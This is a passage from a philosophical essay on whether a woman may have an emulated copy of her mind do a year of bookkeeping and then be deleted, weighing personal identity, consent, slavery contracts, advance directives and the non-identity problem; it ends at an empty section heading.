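The argument for servitude fails even at that first instant, because it depends on the ambiguity that Walker points out. Ana and her copy are the same type but different tokens, and the token is what has to work late on the ledgers. Similarly, if you and your neighbour each own a copy of *Hamlet*, you have the same play, but that doesn't entitle you to write in her copy.

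Walker also suggests that where metaphysics cannot settle who is who, a society may choose the answer that works best in practice. He uses this test against somaticism, but it gives a different result for servitude, because a society that counted every copy as its original would leave copies with no way to complain about the people who made them work.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) drew a more radical conclusion from cases like these, that identity is not what matters. In *A Response*, a later reply to a critic, he imagines talking with a duplicate of himself and learning that he is about to die. The duplicate tells him not to worry, because it will look after his children and write the book he has planned. Parfit thinks it fairly clear that the duplicate isn't him, since their lives overlap, but he holds that his relation to it is about as good as ordinary survival, because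 that relation contains the connections of memory and character that make survival worth wanting. He admits that he finds this hard to believe.

On Parfit's view, Ana and her copy are two people on 2 March, but nearly everything that matters still holds between them. The copy lacks one day of her memories and has about ten days of its own. Parfit says that a person's connections to herself tomorrow may not be much closer than those to herself next year, though they are far closer than those to herself in forty years. So even after its subjective year, the copy that the clinic deletes in April is about as close to the Ana of February as Ana herself will be the following February. Faster copies lose this closeness sooner. Joe's copy lives 1,000 years a minute, so it is forty years away from him after 2.4 seconds.

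Ana could use this to repair her first premise. She could claim that the copy is related to her in the same way as her future self, without claiming that the copy is her. This version is much harder to refute, but whether it helps her depends on what people are permitted to do to their future selves.

The claim that Ana is using herself also fits badly with her reasons for ordering the copy. Parfit describes an egoist who believes that identity is a deep further fact, beyond memory and character, and that this fact will be missing after fission. This man might still want his successor to live so that the successor could finish his book, but Parfit says he might regard the successor as "a mere instrument" and have no special reason to care about the successor's pain. Ana's attitude is similar. She wants the accounts done and does not expect to feel the boredom, which makes sense only if somebody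 else will feel it.

### What people say about duplicates

Ana might reply that philosophers have lost touch with common sense, and that most people would say the copy is her. Experiments on whether people would say this seem at first to conflict.

Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, ran six experiments with 656 people recruited online. In the first, participants read about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter on Earth. A man immediately steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife, and another steps out on Mars and hugs Derek's mother, while the house on Earth stands empty. When asked for the best description, 70% said that Derek hugged both women. When asked where Derek was, 56% ticked both planets.

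Later experiments tested whether people would make the same judgement when the story changed. When surgeons put each half of Derek's brain into a new body, 73% said he hugged both women. In another version he fetches a shirt from one planet and trousers from the other, and 80% said Derek fetched both. Their answers did not depend on whether the two men stayed on their planets for a second, an hour or a week. The figure was 77% in an experiment where the two men's weights changed while they were apart, in some versions in opposite directions.

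De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, used a case closer to Ana's. They asked 350 people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of their body and brain, and asked, "who do you believe is you?" For one group of 84, the original stayed alive and the story described the copy only from outside. In this group, 87% chose the original, 13% chose both, and nobody chose the copy alone.

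The two results are compatible because no original stays behind in Weaver and Turri's stories. Neither traveller has a better claim to be Derek, so people who don't want to say that he has vanished may as well say that he is in both places. Ana has stayed behind, so the 87% figure is the better guide to her case. De Freitas and Rips also found that the share of people who identified with the copy alone fell from 32% to 16% when the scientists in one story revived the original after killing it.

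Whether people identify with a copy also depends on how the story is told. When De Freitas and Rips described what it was like to wake up in the copy's body, 33% of people identified with the copy alone, compared with 6% of those who read about it from outside. People deciding what to do with a copy will usually imagine it from outside.

De Freitas and Rips doubt that people who answer "both" think of the two men as one person. They told 269 people about a man named Derek who steps out of two teletransporters at once. Among those asked which man was Derek, 62% said both were. Among those asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57% said both could. This is weak evidence for their doubt, since the drop is small and most people still chose both. A final experiment may support it better, because people reported being unable to imagine the two points of view at the same time.

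People may also care equally about two copies without deciding which is the original person. In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) asked people to imagine splitting into two copies and to divide $100,000 between them. According to De Freitas and Rips, most participants divided it evenly. Very few seem to have thought that one copy existed to provide for the other, though neither copy had to compete with a living original.

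None of these stories involves a computer, but for *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, Sytsma and Snater asked 886 people from over 100 countries to imagine either a physical duplicate of themselves or an android running a perfect simulation of their brain. On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed more on average that the physical duplicate would deserve human rights (5.07) than that the android would (4.46). They also agreed more that the physical duplicate would feel pain when injured (4.88, compared with 4.25 for the android). Only 41% of those who took the attention test passed it, but their answers were mostly similar to everyone else's.

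Sytsma and Snater did not ask whether either duplicate would be the same person as the participant. People who are more hesitant to attribute pain to an android would probably not be more willing to consider it the same person as themselves, but this is a guess. No survey can settle what identity consists in, but these surveys do show that not everybody believes Ana's first premise.

### Can you wrong yourself?

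Suppose, though, that Ana and her copy are one person in two places. Weaver and Turri recount an example from Parfit that makes this sound natural. He imagines dividing his mind during a mathematics exam, working on a problem by two methods at once, and then reuniting his mind to write down the answer. Both streams of thought seem to be his. Once reunited, he remembers the work of both halves and gets the marks, whichever half wasted its time on the wrong method.

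If the clinic could merge the copy's year into Ana's memory in April, her arrangement would be something like this. She would remember every ledger and might feel that she had earned her evenings. But the clinic plans to delete the copy, and nothing it went through will ever be part of Ana's experience.

Two streams of experience that never rejoin can have opposed interests, even if both belong to the same person. The copy gets no rest while Ana sleeps, and if the copy takes an afternoon off, Ana may have to do some of the accounts herself. Suppose the technician asks whether Ana wants the work to stop. Ana will say no, the copy running on his computer will say yes, and knowing that they are the same person won't help him. *What Matters in Survival* raises a similar puzzle about one person with two bodies who fights a duel against himself. If one duellist is shot dead, he may have wanted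 very much to live, even though we may not know whether to call his death murder or half a suicide.

The second premise is plausible in ordinary life because the person who makes a plan also carries it out. If Ana decides to work through the weekend, she can change her mind on Sunday morning, or she can finish and have Monday free. The copy can't call off Ana's plan and won't share in the free time, even if we call the two of them one person.

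Parfit thinks that people can wrong themselves even within a single life. He rejects the traditional idea that a rational person cares equally about every part of her future, because psychological connections weaken over the decades, and those connections are one of the reasons people have for caring about their future. If caring less about a distant self can be rational, we can't assume that a boy is irrational when he starts to smoke, knowing but hardly minding that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later.

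Parfit still thinks that we should criticise the boy, but on moral grounds rather than for being irrational. He offers two arguments for this. The first is that the boy makes the world worse by adding to the suffering in it, even though the suffering will be his own. The second is that a person has special obligations to her future self, like those of a parent to a child or a doctor to a patient. On either account, harm that would be wrong to inflict on somebody else is also wrong to inflict on one's own future self. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who cannot vote or defend themselves because they do not exist yet.

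Parfit accepts that this strengthens the case for stopping people from harming themselves, by coercion if necessary. Anyone who values liberty may object to such coercion and prefer to leave smokers alone. But the reasons for leaving a smoker alone apply poorly to Ana. The man who falls ill at sixty-five at least enjoyed the cigarettes at fifteen, whereas the copy gets none of Ana's free evenings. The copy can also object every day for a year, while the man who will regret smoking is not there to object when he lights his first cigarette as a boy.

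So Ana's argument fails even with its repaired premise. If the copy is related to her as her own future self is, Parfit would say that she owes it the care she owes anyone. He also thinks it defensible to hold that, without a deep further fact, nobody has any special reason to care about her own future. That view would not help Ana either, because if she has no more reason to care about her future than about a stranger's, it is hard to see why she should have more right to sacrifice it.

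Immanuel Kant had a different reason from Parfit's for thinking that people can wrong themselves. He held that we must never treat humanity merely as a means, whether in others or in ourselves. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he condemned selling a tooth as partial self-murder, and he denied that anyone could become a slave by contract. He did allow people to hire themselves out for a definite job. A year of bookkeeping would therefore not have troubled him much on its own, but he would probably have objected to the copy's inability to refuse and to its deletion when the job was done.

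Kant himself raised a familiar objection to duties to oneself. If I owe something to myself, it seems that I can release myself from it, as a lender can forgive a debt, and a duty I can cancel at will is hardly a duty. Kant answered by distinguishing a person as a natural being from the same person as a free one, but not everyone finds this convincing. Ana's case doesn't depend on his answer. Even if she and the copy are one person, the copy is the part of her that bears the burden, so the release would have to come from the copy, and Ana cannot grant it on the copy's behalf in March. What she agreed to in February is a separate question.

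The argument for servitude works on very few views. On the bodily view, the no-branching view and Lewis's view, the copy of a living original is another person. On Walker's view, the copy is the same person only in a sense that gives Ana no authority over it, and on Parfit's, she must treat it at least as well as she should treat her future self. To accept the argument, someone would have to believe that Ana and her copy are literally one person while both are awake, and that nobody can wrong themselves.

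Even together, these two premises permit more than Ana would want. If the copy is Ana, then it may do to her anything she may do to it. Suppose it got control of a robot body, locked her in the clinic with a year's worth of ledgers, and went home to cook the dinner it remembers planning. By the same premises, it would have wronged nobody. If Ana thinks she could complain about this, she has to allow that the copy can complain about its treatment too.

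## Whose consent counts, and when?

In February Ana read the clinic's form and signed it. If the copy wakes on 1 March and objects to the ledgers, the technician can show it the signature, and the copy will remember writing it. But three things might count as consent: the agreement Ana gave before the scan, the copy's memory of giving it, and anything the copy agrees to after it wakes.

### What each consent can authorise

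Ana's agreement in February authorises what the clinic does to Ana. Without it, scanning her would be an assault, and keeping a record of her brain would invade her privacy. She would have been wronged even if the copy loved its work. But her agreement covers only her own body, records and money. On most views of identity, the copy is a separate adult, and nobody has asked for its consent.

Remembering a promise isn't the same as having made one, even if it feels the same from the inside, so the copy's memory of agreeing doesn't by itself fill this gap. If the clinic had added a false memory of signing on for twenty years, the copy would recall it just as vividly but wouldn't be bound by it. In Ana's case somebody did sign, so the memory is good evidence that the copy understands the plan and that a person of its character once found it acceptable. But the copy also remembers that Ana expected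 somebody else to wake up and do the bookkeeping, so it remembers agreeing to a year of somebody else's work.

Only consent given after the copy wakes comes from the one who will do the work. It comes too late to authorise the copy's creation, but it can authorise the year of bookkeeping if the copy knows what the year involves and can safely refuse, both at the start and later. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that no AI capable of informed consent should be put to work without it, and they include brain emulations among the minds they discuss.

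The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* forecasts a society of emulations, expects the remembered consent to last. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, he doesn't think copies will resist being "ended" when their task is done. The reviewer expects serious conflict because each copy would be fully aware and have its own identity. Hanson may be right about some people, but he is forecasting what copies would say, and a clinic can find that out by asking them.

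### A promise made by an earlier self

If Ana promises something in February, she has to keep the promise in March. When her copy wakes, it is about as close to the Ana of February as Ana herself is, so perhaps it has to keep her promises too.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, doubts that promises bind people indefinitely even in ordinary life. When only weak psychological connections link a person to the one who promised, he finds it more plausible that the commitment has lapsed. Someone might try to prevent this by saying "I, and all my later selves, shall help you", but he thinks we could plausibly reply that she can bind only her present self. This doubt won't help the copy on its first day, when the connections are strong. A simpler defence is that, even if the copy inherits Ana's promises, she never promised to do the bookkeeping. She promised to pay the clinic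 and to let it use her scan.

Suppose Ana had worded the form more carefully and written, "Whichever of us wakes at the clinic will do the accounts, and if she asks you to stop, ignore her." Parfit describes a similar request. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be canceled only by his wife. He makes her promise never to cancel it, even if he begs. In middle age he does beg. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the cynic he has become can't release her from it. The clinic could claim that it owes the same loyalty to Ana as she was in February.

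But the Russian's wife only stops her husband from keeping some land, whereas the clinic would be forcing somebody to work. The later selves also object for different reasons. On this view, the husband can't release his wife from her promise because he has lost the ideals that made him the man she made it to. The copy still has Ana's ideals and temper, and it objects because it has found out that it is the copy. If it is close enough to the Ana of February to inherit her promise, it is also close enough to withdraw her instruction. The Ana at home may want the instruction to stand, but then the clinic has conflicting orders from two people with an equal claim to give them, and it is confining only one of them.

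Ana might say that she was just protecting her plan from a failure of nerve. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, discusses people who know that they will choose differently when the time comes than they would if they could settle the matter now. His examples include going off a high board and stage fright. A nervous diver may sensibly ask a friend to ignore her protests, and she may herself be glad afterwards that she dived, but the copy will never enjoy Ana's free evenings. Parfit also notes that we ignore such protests because something, such as addiction or extreme stress, is clouding the person's judgement. When nothing clouds it, most of us think the person can always release us from the earlier request. A copy that calmly explains why it would rather not spend its only year on ledgers is in that position.

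### An advance directive

An advance directive gives instructions for one's future medical care. It resembles Ana's form because the person who signs it and the person it affects may want different things. But it takes effect only if the patient loses the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that until then, doctors must defer to the patient's current wishes. Any copy that can do a year's accounts has the capacity to decide, so by the same rule the technician can't use Ana's signature to override the copy's refusal.

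Even philosophers who give the earlier self a great deal of authority would not extend it to this copy. Ronald Dworkin thinks that a patient's earlier wishes should prevail over her present interests once she can no longer act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". Agnieszka Jaworska is less willing to override the present patient. On her view, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who still cares about her family, but is too confused to act on that concern, keeps her authority, and other people should help her live by what she values. The copy can both value things and act on its values, so its present wishes count on either view.

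The copy may also know more than Ana did. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* discusses Margo, a dementia patient who seems to enjoy her life although she had earlier signed a directive asking not to be kept alive. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that Margo signed without knowing what that life would be like. The paper replies that people make decisions all the time without knowing how they will turn out. That reply is fair when someone is risking her own future, but it is much weaker for Ana, who had never been an emulation or waited three days for an answer from someone who was asleep. Her copy will soon know what this is like, and unlike Margo, it can weigh what it knows and give an informed answer.

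A directive would be useful if the scan went wrong. If the copy woke confused, distressed and unable to follow a question, someone would have to decide for it. The usual rules depend on whether the patient was ever competent. If so, the decision-maker follows the patient's directive or tries to work out what the patient would have chosen. If not, the decision-maker does what is best for the patient. It is unclear which rule applies to a damaged copy. If it is a continuation of Ana, it was once competent and her instructions count, but if it is a new person, it has never made a competent decision. The difference may matter less in practice than in theory because, as the Encyclopedia points out, what is best for someone depends largely on what she cares about, and a damaged copy may still care about much of what Ana does. On either view, it would be sensible for Ana to write "If it is suffering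 and cannot speak, stop the program", but not "If it complains, carry on".

### A parent deciding for a child

Children don't agree to be born, and few people think this makes having them wrong. Hanson's blog post *On Disowning Descendants* asks readers to study the lives of possible descendants, emulations included, from the inside before rejecting them. In the comments, two readers argued about whether anyone may create such beings without their consent. One said a person who copies himself gives stronger consent than a parent does. We know fairly well what the copy would want, because the man who agreed moments earlier had the same mind. Copying an adult is also less of an imposition than making a child live through years of dependence. So anyone who objects to copying should object even more to having children.

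The other reader replied that the original had agreed to be copied but had not agreed to live as the copy. The original could relax on a luxurious island and choose for the copy a life of drudgery that he would never accept himself. Society also makes parents care for their children or give them to someone who will, whereas copies in Hanson's future might have no such protection.

The first reader is right that copying gives better evidence than having a child does, since no parent can consult an adult with the mind of the child they are about to have. But this is evidence of what someone would accept, and Ana could give much better evidence by agreeing to do the year's work herself than by agreeing that her copy will do it. The first reader was also defending something milder than Ana's plan, because he assumed that copies would own themselves and could shut themselves down painlessly at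 any time.

The comparison with parents doesn't help Ana much. Parents decide for a child because the child can't yet decide, they are supposed to do so for the child's good, and their authority ends when the child grows up. A copy of an adult is already grown up when it wakes. A mother may make her young son practise the piano, but she can't commit him at birth to doing her accounts when he is thirty. The copy would otherwise have had no life, so there is a further question of whether it can complain about being created for this one. The same question arises for children, but creating a child has never given parents a right to that child's labour as an adult.

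In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill complained that people treated a man's children almost as if they were literally part of him. He wrote that a person should be free to run his own life, but not to do as he likes when acting for someone else "under the pretext that the affairs of another are his own affairs". Ana is more likely than a Victorian father to mistake someone else's affairs for her own, because her copy has her name, memories and handwriting.

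### A contract of slavery

Perhaps the form is better understood as a contract. The copy cannot leave, and the clinic will delete it at the end of the year, so the contract amounts to service for life. *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery* (Ellerman, 2024) shows that such contracts have a long history. Under Roman law, a free person over twenty could become a slave by letting himself be sold to share the price. In the decade before the American Civil War, at least six states passed laws under which free Black people could "voluntarily" become slaves.

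Mill thought that no court should enforce a contract in which someone sells herself into slavery. We normally leave people's choices alone because we respect their liberty, and because their choosing something is evidence that they find it at least bearable. Someone who sells herself into slavery uses her liberty to give up all later use of it. From then on, her continued service isn't evidence that she can bear it, because she can't leave. Mill concluded that freedom can't include the freedom "not to be free". He also thought that people should be able to back out of almost any contract that isn't about money.

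Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), disagreed. He held that people who move to a privately owned town can give up any say in how it is run, and that a free system would likewise let an individual sell himself into slavery. The reasoning is that if my rights are mine, I may give them away, and anyone who stops me is restricting my freedom in order to protect it. Another libertarian, Walter Block, says the only problem with real slavery was that the slaves had not agreed to it. Nozick reportedly accepted later in life that some rights should be inalienable, meaning that nobody can give them up even by consent.

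Even if we accept Nozick's defence in full, it doesn't cover what Ana did in February. It permits people to sell what is theirs, and she sold a year of somebody else's life. Mill's objection is stronger here than against an ordinary slavery contract, where the signature is at least evidence that the signer thought she could bear the life she was choosing. Ana's signature is hardly evidence of that, because she knew when she signed that she would be at home while her copy served the year.

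The two philosophers really disagree only if the copy itself signs after waking. Ellerman says the trouble with slavery contracts is that nobody can carry them out, even when the consent is clear and free. A person can agree to be a mere instrument, but she can only obey, and she still decides whether to obey. The law recognises this by holding both servant and master responsible when the servant commits a crime on the master's orders. Ellerman imagines a man who contracts to be his rich neighbour's dog in return for walks and good meat. If the neighbour tires of the arrangement and has the man killed, he has committed murder, because the contract never turned the man into a dog. Similarly, a copy that signed the clinic's form would still be a person when the clinic deleted it.

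Copying poses some difficulty for this argument. The eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, whom Ellerman credits with developing it, wrote that no man can really change his judgements and affections at another's pleasure. A clinic that could edit an emulation might be able to make such changes. But the edited copy would still make its own judgements with its altered mind, so the clinic would have changed the copy's will without acquiring it.

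A more awkward problem is that Ellerman's argument may also rule out ordinary employment. An employee can't hand over her agency either, and Ellerman quotes a writer who says that any decisive critique of voluntary slavery would also condemn the employment contract. Most people who reject voluntary slavery don't want to reject paid work too, and they can avoid doing so by adding Mill's point about backing out. An employee who follows instructions all day can still resign, so her staying is some evidence that she finds the job worth doing. If that is the difference, then the copy may take the bookkeeping job, but it can't sign away its right to quit.

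### Ana and nine copies

So far Ana has known that she will be the one at home. Suppose instead she thinks she could wake as one of the copies. She orders nine, each to do a year's work for a different client, and reasons that on 1 March ten people will wake remembering the scanner, any of whom could be her. Nine of the ten will be workers, so by her reasoning she has a 10% chance of going home and a 90% chance of a year's bookkeeping followed by deletion. If she accepts those odds, she seems to have taken the same risk that she imposed on the copies, which would answer the complaint about the man on the island.

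These odds would also give her a reason to be careful. Suppose that, compared with not being copied, the free evenings and the money are worth 10 to her and waking as a worker is worth −2. With one copy, her expected gain is half of 10 minus half of 2, or 4. With nine copies, it is a tenth of 10 minus nine tenths of 2, or −0.8, so she should refuse. But she would first have to decide whether to count people or days. Each copy lives ten days for every one of hers, so while the work lasts, workers live about 99% of the days that the ten of them live through.

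On most views of identity, Ana can't reason this way. On the bodily view, she knows she will walk home. The same is true on the best-candidate version of the no-branching rule, because she keeps the brain that went into the scanner. Lewis would say ten women lay down together, but if Noonan is right, none of them could single herself out beforehand and give herself a one-in-ten chance. Parfit would say that what matters in survival holds between Ana and each of the ten, and that there is no further fact about which of them she will be.

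The reasoning fits best with what Parfit calls the Simple View, on which any future person is either wholly me or wholly someone else, however similar our minds are. On this view, only one of the ten is Ana, though she may be unable to tell where she will wake if nothing about brains or memories settles which one she is. If she goes home, nine other people do the work, and if she wakes as a worker, eight other people work alongside her while another goes home to her flat. In both cases, she accepted the odds only for herself.

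Emily Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, doubts that such odds are well founded. A sleeper who wakes without knowing the time can estimate it, because a biological process determined when she woke. Adlam argues in *Questioning Self-Location* that no process drops you into one of your duplicates, so the question "which one am I?" makes sense only for someone who has already woken and can point to herself. Even then, in Gao's (2026) summary, the physical facts don't rationally constrain how confident she should be. Other philosophers think that people who can't tell which duplicate they are should divide their confidence evenly. They could accept the 90% figure for someone who has just woken and hasn't opened her eyes, but it doesn't follow that Ana faced a 90% risk in February.

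The forum post *Duplication versus probability* points out another difference between copying and gambling. A 50% chance of each of two outcomes differs from a certainty of both. If Ana staked a year of her life on a ten-sided die, there would be a one-in-ten chance that nobody had to work, whereas if she orders nine copies, nine people will certainly have to.

Suppose all these doubts are mistaken and the gamble was real. The copies then have a reason to cooperate that Ana's single copy lacked, because each remembers taking the chance and would have gone home if she had won. A copy who now refuses to work looks like someone who agreed to draw straws for the washing-up and walked off when she lost. This argument has some force, and a fair-minded copy might do a few weeks of work because of it. But losing the draw wouldn't justify locking someone in the kitchen for a year. If Ana can't sell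 herself into slavery, she can't gamble herself into it either, since Mill's objection applies to both. Losing a bet can create a debt or a duty to apologise, but the loser still has the right to leave.

The draw would be fairer if the clinic made nine physical duplicates, woke all ten women in identical rooms, and asked each of them to accept the scheme before anyone learned who was the original. Everyone who might serve would then have been asked, and each would have a personal reason to refuse bad terms. The women's minds would be nearly identical, so their answers wouldn't be independent and would probably all be the same. But each woman would be answering for herself, which the signature in February didn't allow. They would still need a way to withdraw after nine of them learned that they were the duplicates.

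### How to get a yes

If only the copy's own consent can authorise the work, the clinic has a strong incentive to get that consent, and it has ways of getting it that no ordinary employer has.

Greta's copy in "White Christmas" says yes after six months alone, which Reactor's *Digital Doubles Halve the Grief* (2025) calls a twisted kind of "onboarding". Nobody would call this consent, and the speed matters as well as the cruelty. A jailer who wants to break a prisoner with six months of solitude has to feed and guard him for six months, during which a lawyer might turn up or the jailer might reconsider. Matt can put the copy through those six months in a minute, so even offering it unlimited time to decide could be a threat.

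A clinic could avoid threats by choosing whom to copy. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) predicted that most emulations would effectively be slaves, partly because the humans who made them could choose docile people to copy. He calls this a great outcome because he thinks emulations wouldn't be conscious. Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that he had read up on the economics of slavery and still couldn't find a rationale for the claim that all emulations would be slaves.

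Selection is a problem for consent even if the forecast is wrong. Employers often choose willing people, which is fine, but a firm that needs 10,000 bookkeepers must normally offer terms that 10,000 different people will accept. If it can copy one bookkeeper, it needs only that person's agreement, and it can look for the most compliant bookkeeper in the country. All 10,000 copies may then sincerely agree to conditions that almost anyone else would refuse. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman think consent is necessary but not reliably sufficient. They mention both the compliant person whose copies become an "enormous exploited underclass" and consent that somebody has engineered. The clinic could also select for mood by scanning Ana on the last day of a good holiday, when a year of bookkeeping seems easy.

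Caplan also describes an owner who makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives to excel, and records what they achieve. The owner then tells all the other copies to perform at that level or suffer horrible pain. Ordinary workers have some protection because their employer doesn't know how hard they could work, and this experiment removes that protection. An owner could use the same method to learn which argument, threat or kindness makes Ana say yes.

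The clinic could also keep restarting the copy until it agrees. Suppose the copy has a 5% chance of saying yes each time it wakes. The chance of at least one yes is 64% after twenty attempts and 99.4% after a hundred. If each attempt takes ten minutes of the copy's time, a hundred take the clinic an hour and forty minutes. The copy that finally agrees isn't lying or frightened, and it knows nothing about the others. But ninety-nine refusals are much better evidence of what Ana's copies want than one acceptance. An exact rerun would give the same answer, so the clinic would have to change something between attempts, such as the technician's tone or the light in the simulated room, until a copy agreed. It would also end each copy that refused, because it refused. An honest clinic would have to treat the first refusal as the answer, and it would need a place for that copy to go.

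### Terms set in advance

A short piece of fiction that a writer called DataPacRat drafted in 2015 works out what such terms might look like. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* is a user guide from 2040 for a man known as LoadBear, who died in 2028 and woke as an emulation in 2037. His running copies want as many backups of him as possible, so they let anyone download and run him, free of charge, under these conditions:

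| Subject | LoadBear's terms |
|---|---|
| Speed | The user may run him slower than normal speed, and the guide often recommends running him faster. |
| Rollback | Returning him to an earlier saved state needs his prior consent, because it is much the same as deleting the running copy. |
| Deletion | A user who no longer wants him should pause and store him, or pass the stored copy to someone who will keep it. |
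| Editing | The user needs his permission first, or a recognised third party's finding that the edit is necessary. |
| Outside contact | He must have uncensored access to at least one of seven named bodies, including the government of Canada. |
| Debt | He owes the user for the cost of running him, but must have a reasonable chance of paying it off or else go free. |
| Exit | If the user breaks the terms, he counts himself as free and will probably try to move to another computer. |

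He can waive a term only while competent, so a user can't get him drunk and hold him to what he says. Ana's form could borrow most of this. Outside contact may matter most, because without it nobody would learn that the clinic had broken the other terms. The speed clause would need more work, because at ten times normal speed, a helpline that answers within an hour could leave the copy waiting for what feels like ten hours. The clinic should slow the copy down as soon as it asks for help.

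But the terms don't solve the problem of consent. Each new LoadBear starts from the original scan, which contains his memories only up to his death, so he wakes with no memory of the Instrument and learns from a script that it applies to him. Unlike Ana's copy, who at least remembers signing something, he is told that his other copies have signed for him. According to the guide, he would cooperate anyway because the user can slow or delete him and because he wants a reputation for keeping his word. Those reasons don't show that he freely accepted the arrangement. The terms also don't always protect him. The guide lists 2,387 running LoadBears and another 182 that failed to check in and are presumed or confirmed to have been paused or deleted.

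The debt clause is the most troubling. LoadBear wakes owing money for computing time he never asked for. Ellerman reports a similar argument from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, who held that a child born to a slave owed the master lifelong service because the master had fed it before it could work. Debt can also undermine a formal right to leave. The libertarian Murray Rothbard insisted that a man who agrees to work for seven years may quit early, because he still owns his body. Caplan, in *Bet On It Book Club*, replies that financial penalty clauses are a very large loophole in this right. If Ana's copy could resign at any time but would then owe the clinic for the scan, the hardware and the lost fees, it would probably keep working.

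Advance terms are much easier to defend if they bind only the people running the copy. As Parfit notes, nobody denies that I can promise you I will help someone else. The clinic can promise Ana in February that it will treat her copy in certain ways, and the copy can hold it to that promise without having signed anything. The bookkeeping part of the form then becomes an offer that the copy can accept or decline when it wakes. If it declines, Ana has to do her own accounts, and the clinic may owe her a refund.

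A copy that declines still needs hardware to run on. In LoadBear's world, renting the hardware to run a copy for a year costs about $7,000, and storing it costs about $200, so a user can nearly always afford to pause a copy instead of deleting it. But a pause helps the copy only if someone will eventually restart it. A clinic that offers a choice between a year of ledger work and indefinite storage still puts a lot of pressure on the copy to choose the work. To make the offer fair, Ana or the clinic would have to set aside enough money before the scan to keep the copy running if it says no.

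## Can a copy complain of a life it would not otherwise have had?

A clinic that had to set money aside for every copy that refused the job might make no copies. Ana's copy would then not have had to do the ledgers, but it would also have missed whatever it enjoys about its year, such as the music it plays while it works. If it would rather have this year than nothing, the clinic can argue that it has no grounds for complaint.

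### The slave child

Philosophers usually discuss this defence through a case about an ordinary child. Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, imagines a couple who sign a binding contract with a rich man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to be his slave, in return for $50,000. Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, adds that the couple want the money for a yacht and that the master turns out to be reasonably enlightened. The boy grows up with a life worth living, and he would agree that it is.

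Kavka calls the couple's conduct outrageous, but it is hard to say how they wronged the boy. If they had refused the contract, they might have had no child. Any child they did have would almost certainly have been conceived at a different moment, from a different egg or sperm, and so would have been someone else. Refusing would not have given this boy a free childhood, because he would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying how an act wrongs someone who would not exist without it and whose life is worth living.

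The problem depends on a comparative account of harm, on which an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The contract did not harm the boy by that test. The problem also depends on Parfit's idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone", so if signing the contract was bad for nobody, it wasn't wrong.

A few philosophers accept this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin thinks our outrage comes from a confusion. People whose lives go badly because of somebody's choice are usually worse off than they would otherwise have been, he says, and we find it hard to keep in mind that the slave child isn't. *The Nonidentity Problem* replies that philosophers have had this distinction clearly in mind for decades and still object to such choices.

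Like the couple, the clinic can argue that the arrangement has left nobody worse off, because nobody would have started the emulation except to do Ana's accounts, and the copy's year is worth living.

### Which comparison?

Suppose we score how well the year goes for the copy. Never being made scores 0, being made and serving scores 10, and being made and set free scores 40. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the comparison each side is making.

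| Comparison | Difference | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving (10) with never made (0) | +10 | The clinic, to show that the copy has gained |
| Serving (10) with free (40) | −30 | The copy, to show that it has lost |
| Free (40) with never made (0) | +40 | Someone who defends copying but not servitude |

The clinic's comparison works only if a life of service scores above 0, so it would not excuse what Joe's copy goes through. A maker might raise the score by designing a copy to enjoy serving, which the philosopher Steve Petersen would allow for robots. Scoring never existing as 0 is also open to dispute. David Heyd thinks that nobody can sensibly compare a life with never existing. If he is right, no copy can claim that its maker left it worse off than if it had never existed, but the clinic can't claim to have given it a gain of 10 either.

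Kavka set up his case so that the boy could not have been free. The couple would not have had that boy if they had refused the contract, and they could not back out once they had signed. Ana's copy could have been free. The clinic has her scan on a disk, and on 1 March it can run the scan and put the emulation to work, or run the same scan on the same machine and let the emulation go. The technician's purpose does not make these two different copies. So on a comparative account that considers everything the clinic could have done, the clinic has harmed the copy by putting it to work.

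The clinic may reply that it could have freed the copy but would never have made one if it had to free it. Some of Heyd's remarks suggest that this reply is enough to answer the copy's complaint. On his view, a maker who has the option of creating nobody can't make things worse for the person it creates, even if it could have given that same person a better life.

This principle is very hard to accept. Suppose a couple have one frozen embryo, and a free pill would protect the resulting child from a lifelong illness. They don't take the pill, explaining that they would never have used the embryo if they had been required to take it. The explanation may be true, but their daughter could have been healthy, and she can reasonably complain that she isn't. A scan on a disk is like that embryo, and letting the copy leave is like taking the pill.

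Kavka's story also splits the clinic's role between two parties. The couple bring the boy into existence, and the rich man keeps him. Only the couple's part is puzzling. The boy already exists when the rich man keeps him, and nobody needs a theory of future people to see why it is wrong not to free him. Once the copy is awake, the clinic is in the rich man's position. It can no longer choose never to have made the copy, and each morning it chooses between 10 and 40.

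The clinic might say that it can't afford to give the copy a life that scores 40, since a free copy needs a computer to run on. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggests that a copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and still find life worth living if it earned enough. Debt has its own dangers for a copy, but a free bookkeeper repaying a loan might score 25, which is still better than 10.

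### When servitude is the only life on offer

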